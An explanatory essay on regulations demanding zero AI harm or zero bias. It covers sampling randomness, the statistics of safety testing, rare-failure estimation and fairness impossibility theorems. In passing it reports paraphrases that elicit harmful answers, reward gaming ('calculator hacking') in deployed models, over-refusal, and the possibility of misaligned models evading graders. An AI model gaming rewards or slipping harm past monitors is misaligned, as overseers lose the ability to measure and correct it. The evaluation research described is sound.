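# What happens when AI safety rules demand absolute zero rates of harm

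## What does a rule that demands zero harm require?

Most safety rules set a numerical limit. A US water utility, for example, may deliver water with a trace of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical, as long as the amount stays under a legal limit. An absolute rule, by contrast, permits no instance of a named harm. Legislators have applied absolute rules to food and cosmetics for decades, and governments have recently tried similar wording for artificial intelligence.

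An absolute rule requires a harm rate of zero, meaning that the named harm occurs in none of the outputs, decisions or products covered, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve this. Nearly every product that people use in large numbers has a harm rate above zero. Absolute rules are still attractive because few politicians want to vote for a law that lets a chatbot sometimes give out bomb-making instructions. How much trouble such a rule causes depends on what "zero" refers to, and the word has at least four meanings in regulation.

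### Four meanings of zero

Sometimes a zero-harm rule bans an act. The classic example from food law is the Delaney Clause, a US provision against cancer-causing additives. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the version for color additives: a dye "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" once the government finds that it induces cancer "in man or animal". Nobody may use an unlisted dye. Manufacturers choose their ingredients, so they can obey this strict rule perfectly by leaving the dye out, and know that they have complied.

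A demand that a product or output contain none of something is much harder to meet. China's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI included such demands. In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), AI-generated content "may not contain" "false information", among other things, and "shall be true and accurate". An AI firm decides how to train its model and which filters to run, but it doesn't choose the sentences in each reply, and some falsehoods turn up anyway. So a firm could do everything right and still break the rule.

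Zero tolerance is an enforcement policy under which any detected instance, however small, triggers a sanction. The burden on a firm therefore depends on how often inspectors check and on the detection limit of their test, which is the smallest amount or rate the test can find. When a laboratory buys a better instrument, the policy becomes stricter even though its wording stays the same. The policy may also give a firm a reason not to test its own products thoroughly.

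Zero can also be a goal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets two figures for many drinking-water contaminants. The first is a health goal with no legal force. EPA sets it without considering what treatment plants can do, so water systems sometimes cannot meet it. The goal is zero for microbes, because a single virus or bacterium may make someone ill, and for carcinogens with no known safe dose. The second figure is the legal limit for utilities, which EPA sets as close to the goal as is feasible after considering cost. *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (EPA, 2009) lists a goal of zero for carbon tetrachloride and a limit of 0.005 milligrams per liter. A utility whose water contains 0.004 milligrams per liter therefore complies with the limit even though it misses the goal.

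### Limits and reasonable care

The enforceable half of EPA's scheme is a threshold, a stated number that separates compliance from violation. A utility can send a sample to a laboratory and find out whether it complies. Where no affordable and reliable measurement exists, EPA prescribes a treatment procedure instead. Somebody has to pick the number, and whoever does so publicly accepts some harm. The D.C. Circuit described that choice in connection with the Clean Air Act, which asks for an "ample margin of safety". It had held that this does not mean a "risk-free" environment, and that EPA has to judge which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live". A threshold amounts to a decision about how much residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, the public will tolerate.

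A de minimis exception can also soften a rule that has no number. This legal doctrine lets an authority disregard trivial violations or risks. Its name comes from a Latin maxim that the court translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Where the exception applies, a rule that reads as zero means something like "nearly zero". The rule keeps its literal meaning if a legislature has excluded the exception.

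Some scholars distrust managing risk by degrees. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), points out that risk regulation "typically assumes a technology will be adopted despite its harms". Setting a tolerable level of harm presupposes that the product will be on the market, while a ban leaves room for the view that it shouldn't be. Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify, and that it typically does little to compensate people who are hurt. These are real drawbacks, and they probably help explain why absolute wording keeps coming back.

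The other main alternative to an absolute rule is a duty of reasonable care. A firm complies if it takes the precautions a sensible firm in its position would take, even if harm then occurs. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have placed such a duty on the developers and users of certain AI systems, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the governor signed a replacement without the duty on May 14, 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the duty under "vague standards and AI-governance requirements". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, lists it among "important safety and testing requirements". Both descriptions seem fair, since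 a firm can meet a duty of care but can't work out in advance exactly how much care is enough.

### Why a chatbot has a harm rate

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is less predictable than a recipe that either includes a dye or doesn't, because its answers depend partly on chance. The model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Each token affects all the later ones, so a single unusual pick near the start ("Sure" instead of "Sorry") can turn a refusal into an answer. The same prompt can get a safe reply many times and then a harmful one.

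In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that determines the random draws). Another model labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels on different tries. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the labeling model. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a switch from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counts as a change. Also, in the model Larsen examined most closely, the least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, and the few prompts about self-harm were very stable.

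A second experiment counted only harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. They did not use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once at temperature zero. Over 10,000 tries at temperature one, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages are shares of questions, not of all answers, and for many questions the harmful answer was so rare that a single try would almost certainly have missed it.

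Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a harmful output its elicitation probability. They found that this chance is often small and above zero. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

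With enough queries this gets close to certainty, even when every single p is tiny.

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is harmful. It then produces an average of 100 harmful conversations a day. If the conversations are independent, the chance of a day with none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the firm running the chatbot cuts the harm rate a hundredfold, the average falls to one harmful conversation a day, but the firm still violates a zero-harm rule on about 63% of days. To have a 95% chance of going a full year without a violation, it would need a harm rate of roughly one in 700 billion.

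Real chatbots appear to be further from zero than the invented one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models produced disallowed content in live ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, the rate per 100,000 replies was 3.7 for self-harm, 4.6 for extremism, 13.7 for violence and 110.2 for sexual content, and none of the nine categories compared had a rate of zero. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 on self-harm, where the earlier rate was 5.6, but worse on extremism, where it was 0.1. An AI grader labeled the replies, and graders make mistakes, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

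The invented chatbot is also fairly small compared with ChatGPT. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day. The audience has since grown to more than a billion active users by OpenAI's count, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

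The hypothetical chatbot behaves the same way in every row below, but the type of rule makes a large difference to the firm.

| Type of rule | A version for the chatbot | Result at 100 harmful conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an act | Do not sell a bomb-making assistant | The firm complies if it sells none |
| Demand for clean output | No reply may contain bomb-making instructions | Violation every day |
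| Zero tolerance | A fine for each harmful reply that an inspector finds | Depends on how hard the inspector looks |
| Zero goal with a separate limit | Aim for none; at most one in 500,000 | The firm complies and misses the goal |
| Threshold | At most one in 10 million | Violation until the chatbot is ten times safer |
| Reasonable care | Take the precautions a careful firm would take | Depends on the precautions |

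### What the firm can try

The obvious response is a filter that stops suspicious conversations, but filters also stop harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a test or model wrongly flags. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a group before anyone makes a prediction. For the chatbot, the base rate of harm is one conversation in a million, so even a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would stop about a million harmless conversations a day to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Models make a similar mistake without any filter when they over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. An absolute rule against harmful output does not penalize any of these mistakes.

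The firm also has to show that it complies. Even if a large test produces no harmful replies, the true rate could still be above zero. The test supports only an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A regulator can make the firm's task manageable by setting a pass mark, the share of test items that a system must handle correctly to win approval. But a regulator who sets the pass mark below 100% accepts some failures, at least on the test.

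Under an absolute rule on outputs, the firm has no such number to aim at. There is no known way to bring a running chatbot's harm rate to zero, and no test that would prove the firm had succeeded. The firm could withdraw the product, make the chatbot refuse so many requests that it becomes useless, search for harm less often, or carry on and hope that the regulator will be sensible.

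## Can testing show that a harm rate is zero?

A firm usually tests a chatbot by sending it prompts and counting the replies that a grader, often another language model, labels harmful. A count of zero does not prove that the firm complies with an absolute rule, because the chatbot could still cause quite a lot of harm.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose that every test has the same chance p of producing a harmful reply, and that the tests are independent. A single test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable fluke. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the upper confidence bound, and it solves

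(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests find no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Food inspectors who sample lots and drug makers who test for sterility face the same limit.

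The table applies the rule to the invented chatbot, which has 100 million conversations a day and a true harm rate of one in a million.

| Clean tests | Upper confidence bound | Harmful conversations a day that the result still allows | Chance that this chatbot gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 5% |

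Safety test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to Jones and colleagues. This chatbot would almost always pass a test of that size. Even after 3 million clean tests, it could be having 100 harmful conversations a day. A year without violations would require a rate of about one in 700 billion. To show that the chatbot had reached that rate, the firm would need about 2.1 trillion clean tests, equal to more than 57 years of the chatbot's traffic.

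An inspector has a much easier job, because one confirmed harmful reply proves that the rate is above zero. Where the state only punishes the failures it finds, a defender of absolute rules could fairly compare them to ordinary prohibitions. Nobody has to prove in advance that they will never steal, and the police step in when somebody does. The comparison doesn't help a firm that has to demonstrate compliance before it may sell anything.

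When failures are rare, small tests can't show whether a safety measure reduced them. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model that occasionally writes insecure code for comparing two secret values. They trained it further on secure examples, then tested both versions. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures at all, so they couldn't tell whether failures had become rarer. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had helped.

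Measuring a low rate precisely takes even more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a tester needs about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of one in a million.

### Mistakes by the grader

The rule of three assumes that testers can always tell a harmful reply from a harmless one. This is nearly true for some failures, such as the insecure-code example, where a short program checks whether the model wrote the bad comparison. No such program exists for advice that encourages self-harm, so firms rely on graders that make mistakes.

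A grader has a false positive rate, just as a filter does. It also has a sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. If the true harm rate is p, the firm will measure

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Suppose 10 of a million outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine of the harmful outputs and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so the observed rate is about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. If none of the outputs were harmful, the grader would still flag about 1,000. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between 1,000 and 1,009, so this grader cannot distinguish a model with no harmful outputs from one with ten.

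In principle the firm can subtract the false alarms:

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

But the firm then has to know the false positive rate extremely precisely. If the rate is 0.101% and the firm believes it is 0.1%, the grader produces ten extra false flags, as many as there are real harms. To reduce the standard error even to 0.001 percentage points, the firm would need about 10 million outputs that it already knew were harmless, and if it could identify those reliably, it would have little need for the grader.

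It makes more sense to have people read everything the grader flags. A thousand outputs is a manageable number, and careful readers will throw out most of the false alarms. They will never see the tenth harmful output, though, because the grader missed it. If the readers confirm no harm in n tests, the upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 3/(n × sensitivity), so a grader that misses half of the harm doubles the bound. For a kind of harm that the grader cannot recognize, the sensitivity is zero and extra tests are useless. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that get past the grader.

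### Test prompts and real prompts

Even a perfect grader can judge only the replies to the test's prompts, and a slight rewording can turn a refusal into an answer. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that leading language models switch between refusing and complying "at rates of 5–20 percent" when prompts are slightly reworded. They cite *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl also worked on, but the figure in that paper measures something else.

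Stanovsky and colleagues wrote each of 160 dangerous requests in 20 formats, changing details such as capitalization or the introductory phrase but keeping the meaning. They gave every version to eleven open models, and an AI grader scored the 35,200 replies. For most models, the total safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst formats, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it differed by as much as 20.

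The 5–20% is a spread in total scores. It doesn't measure how many individual requests flipped, and that share could be higher because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The models were small or mid-sized, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so calling them "leading" is an overstatement. Some of the spread is probably luck, since the best and worst of 20 noisy scores will always differ a bit. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because about a quarter of the compared pairs differed significantly, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty.

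Rewording a request can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, none of them meant as a trick. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. The chance rose to 19% with the worst paraphrase, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". A firm could test the first wording 100,000 times, see no harmful answers, and still not know that the second wording often produces them.

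Failures also cluster in ordinary tasks. When Kim and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model thousands of versions of one juggling problem, 82% of its errors came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7, so a test set without that fraction would have missed most of them.

Testing on real conversations gives a realistic mix of prompts and leaves the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the forecasts with the rates in live traffic after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

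The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in an earlier model. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

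Those forecasts can help a firm estimate roughly how much harm to expect, but they come nowhere near showing that the rate is zero. Williams and colleagues say they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur nearly 75,000 times a day. The team also used the same graders before and after release, so if a grader misses some type of harm, the forecast and the later measurement can agree and both be wrong.

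### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Several groups have tried to estimate rates too low to count directly. Jones and colleagues used a sample of a few hundred prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt among many thousands would be. In most of their experiments, they used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance that it would write a specific harmful sentence, so they did not need to observe a harmful reply. They did this for 19 questions about chemical and biological hazards, with 100,000 differently worded queries for each.

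The forecast converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample. They then extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n, with n being the number of queries that they expect after release. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

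86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts across all the sample sizes tried were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. This assumption is weakest where the danger is greatest, because people who attack chatbots change their prompts when the old ones fail. The line is also fitted to only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The experiments covered jumps of up to three orders of magnitude, but a firm that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion is making a jump of six. The researchers expect the forecasts to remain accurate at larger scales, but they lacked the resources to check. Because the method always returns a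 probability above zero, it can't be used to certify a model as harmless.

Much of the later work makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = (chance that the real model writes this answer) / (chance that the unsafe version writes it).

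If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the real model writes it one time in 100,000, the answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the real model's harm rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To use it, an outside inspector would need access to the model's parameters, which many firms keep secret.

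Importance sampling can be badly wrong if the unsafe version of a model fails in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues compared it with their own method, which undoes the effect of safety training and keeps changing the model in the same direction, past its state before that training, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the real model. With 1,024 graded outputs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates. In one coding task, the sample from the unsafe version contained none of the faulty programs that the real model had written. Importance sampling put the failure rate at about 1% of its directly measured value, while extrapolation was about 30% too high. In another task, extrapolation was too low by a factor of eight. This evidence comes from one small model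 and short pieces of code.

Some estimators return exactly zero when the true rate is positive. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Versions of importance sampling that search for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest events, so their estimate was zero. A firm with a poor search method could therefore satisfy a regulator who asked only for an estimated harm rate of zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risks may do better with estimators that tend to overestimate.

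Other methods relax some of these requirements:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without an unsafe version. They sample from the original model and spend more of their budget on half-written replies that look likely to end in failure. They still need to read the model's internal signals.
- Kim and colleagues concentrate their tests on the inputs where a model tends to fail, which cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. They tried this on school mathematics problems, and left out the cases in which they saw too few failures to study. Those are the cases closest to zero.
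- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and replies, so an outsider could use their method. They tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, using artificially generated prompts, and they say that the results are not estimates of how often the behavior happens in real use.

These methods can greatly reduce the work needed to check whether a model's harm rate is below a threshold such as one in 10,000. They don't correct the grader's mistakes, and most of them provide little evidence about prompts unlike the ones in the test.

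### Proof and monitoring

A mathematical proof would avoid sampling. Engineers have proved safety properties of the small neural networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have about 300 neurons each. According to Levy and Perl, the computation becomes unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons, and chatbots are far larger. A proof would also require a precise definition of "harmful". Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate instead, and acknowledge that it always leaves some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit.

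A firm can also keep counting after release. Monitoring avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts because it uses real ones, and far more of them than any laboratory test. If the invented chatbot had 100 million conversations in a day and a perfect grader found no harm in them, the upper confidence bound would be three in 100 million. A grader with the 0.1% false positive rate from the earlier example would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations every day. At two minutes each, the firm would need more than 400 full-time reviewers to clear them. It could check a random sample instead, but that would make n small again.

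A month with no observed harm is also weak evidence that the next month will have none. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often changed more while a single model was in service than when a new model replaced it, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

Monitoring finds harm only after a user has received it. That can be good enough when the rule sets a threshold, because the firm can count the failures, repair the model and show that the rate has stayed below the limit. But under an absolute rule, each failure the firm finds is already a violation, and careful monitoring documents those violations in detail.

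## Can a decision system have zero bias?

Absolute rules sometimes target bias instead of harmful content. In 2024, for example, India's government advised AI platforms not to permit any bias. A firm trying to obey such a rule first has to decide how to measure bias, because a system that helps decide whom to jail, hire or lend to can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Two mathematical papers, from 2016 and 2017, show that such a system usually can't treat groups equally by all the common measures at once.

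### Three measures of error

Consider a tool that labels each defendant high or low risk, to help a judge decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Three rates describe how the labels turn out for a group of defendants:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who go on to reoffend.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool wrongly labeled high risk.
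- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool wrongly labeled low risk.

It seems that a fair tool should have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) for every group. If the PPV differs, the label means something different for each group, and a judge has a reason to consider race when reading it. If the FPR differs, people who would not have reoffended are more likely to go to jail in one group than in the other. If the FNR differs, reoffenders in one group are more often wrongly labeled low risk. For tools that give a score instead of a label, the counterpart of equal PPV is calibration. If a tool is calibrated, about 70% of people with a score of 70% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

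### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties the three rates to the base rate, p, which here is the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labeled high risk, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

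FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 350 | 140 |
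| Others labeled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The tool's designer can close this gap only by creating another. If the designer cuts group A's FPR to 7.5% and keeps the PPV at 70%, the tool misses 82.5% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 30% of group B's. If the designer instead raises group B's FPR to 30% to match group A's, the high-risk label would be right 70% of the time in group A but only 37% in group B.

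Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. The argument is short. Call the average score of reoffenders y and the average score of everyone else x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

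p = py + (1 − p)x, which means that p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1. The tool then gives every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%, so it never makes a mistake.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the result. The other is equal base rates, where a tool can satisfy all three conditions, if only by giving everyone the same score, which would not distinguish between them. Nobody predicts crime perfectly, and base rates usually differ at least a little. The theorem also applies to scores from any source, so replacing the software with a human judge would not help.

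Adding more measures of fairness makes zero bias harder to achieve. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three measures: equal selection rates, equal error rates and a slightly looser form of calibration. It also proves that if two groups' data differ in any way, a tool that passes every test on a finite list will fail some other test. This second theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any statistical difference between the groups as a failed test, including differences that nobody would call unfair. Still, it means that a regulator can't certify zero bias by writing a longer list of tests.

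### The COMPAS dispute

The mathematics grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Courts in many parts of the United States use it. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of about 7,200 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones.

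Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both races. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Other researchers also found that the scores were calibrated.

Both sides were roughly right about the facts. Chouldechova points out that the base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. The equation shows how much of the gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, its FPR would still have been about 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

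The base rates are open to dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a data-processing error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica based its case on. More seriously, both ProPublica and Northpointe measured reoffending by new arrests, because nobody has a record of all new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behavior, the data exaggerate the difference in base rates, and a tool that predicts arrests perfectly would reproduce the bias of the police.

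### What a small tolerance changes

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people would object to a tool because its error rate was 25.6% for one group and 23.3% for another. Accepting small gaps like this makes the conflict much easier to manage.

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. With a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. Now allow each measure to differ between the groups by up to five percentage points. A tool could have PPVs of 72.5% and 67.5%, and FNRs of 32.5% and 27.5%. The false positive rates are then 25.6% and 23.3%, so all three measures are within the tolerance.

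Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for such solutions in five real datasets on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes. They tried 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. In 29 of them, they could select a set of people that kept all three measures within a small tolerance. They conclude that a five-point tolerance usually works when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

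The level of the base rates matters as well as the gap between them. One of the failures was a Ukrainian exam on which boys' and girls' base rates differed by only 6.4 points but were both low, at 11% and 4%. A gap of about 21 points between racial groups in a dataset on travel times was manageable because the base rates there were closer to 50%. Selecting fewer people also helps.

These findings are encouraging, but Bell and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they searched for suitable sets of people. A bank doesn't know which applicants will repay, so it may be unable to find a fair selection even if one exists. The findings also don't contradict the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. With a five-point tolerance, base rates that differ by 10 points often seem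 to be close enough. A legislature that writes "no bias" rules out this option because an absolute rule allows no tolerance.

### Whether fairness requires every measure

The theorems are arguably only a problem if fairness requires all of these measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it doesn't, using an example with coins. Each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It never considers the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

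Suppose that room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The error rates are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

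The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to a 50% chance of landing heads. This doesn't seem unfair to anyone, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal PPV. Of the eleven measures Hedden examines, only calibration isn't ruled out, because a given score means the same thing in both rooms.

If Hedden is right, a rule could require calibration alone and still be possible to meet. But calibration is a weak protection, and Hedden doubts that it is sufficient for fairness. In the earlier example, a tool would be perfectly calibrated even if it scored people entirely by their group, giving every member of group A a score of 50% and every member of group B a score of 20%.

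The coin example also leaves out most of what makes race difficult. Hedden acknowledges that room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't influence how a coin lands, while race affects both how people live and what their records look like. In a reply to Hedden, Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different types of predictions need different fairness constraints (summarized in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). The coin example does show that unequal error rates don't prove bias by themselves, but Hedden accepts that they can be a good reason to investigate.

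Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the whole debate is about the wrong problem. If COMPAS predicted perfectly, it would satisfy all three measures of error, but courts that followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, because a larger share of them would reoffend. Green attributes that difference in reoffending to racial inequality, so in his view courts using a flawless tool would punish people for the conditions they had to live in.

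Green recommends changing what happens before and after the prediction. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and bring the base rates closer together. Courts can also make a high score less damaging, for instance by detaining fewer people or offering support to those at high risk. Green reports that some places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. These changes don't alter the equation while base rates differ, so "escaping" is a little strong, but they do reduce the harm a false positive causes. A rule that applies only to the tool's developer can't bring them about, because the developer doesn't control housing policy or the jails.

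### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a legislature chooses the false positive rate as its only measure of bias, and a tool's true rate is exactly 30% in both groups. An auditor checks 1,000 people in each group who did not reoffend. The tool will have mislabeled about 300 in each group, but rarely the same number. The chance of an exact tie is about 2%, so about 98% of audits would find a gap even though the true rates are equal.

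Auditors deal with this by asking whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. If both rates are near 30% and each group has n people, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n) = √(0.42/n).

By convention, a gap counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of catching a real gap (80% power, in statistical terms) needs that gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. For a gap of one percentage point,

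0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.42/n), so n = 0.42 × (2.8/0.01)² ≈ 33,000.

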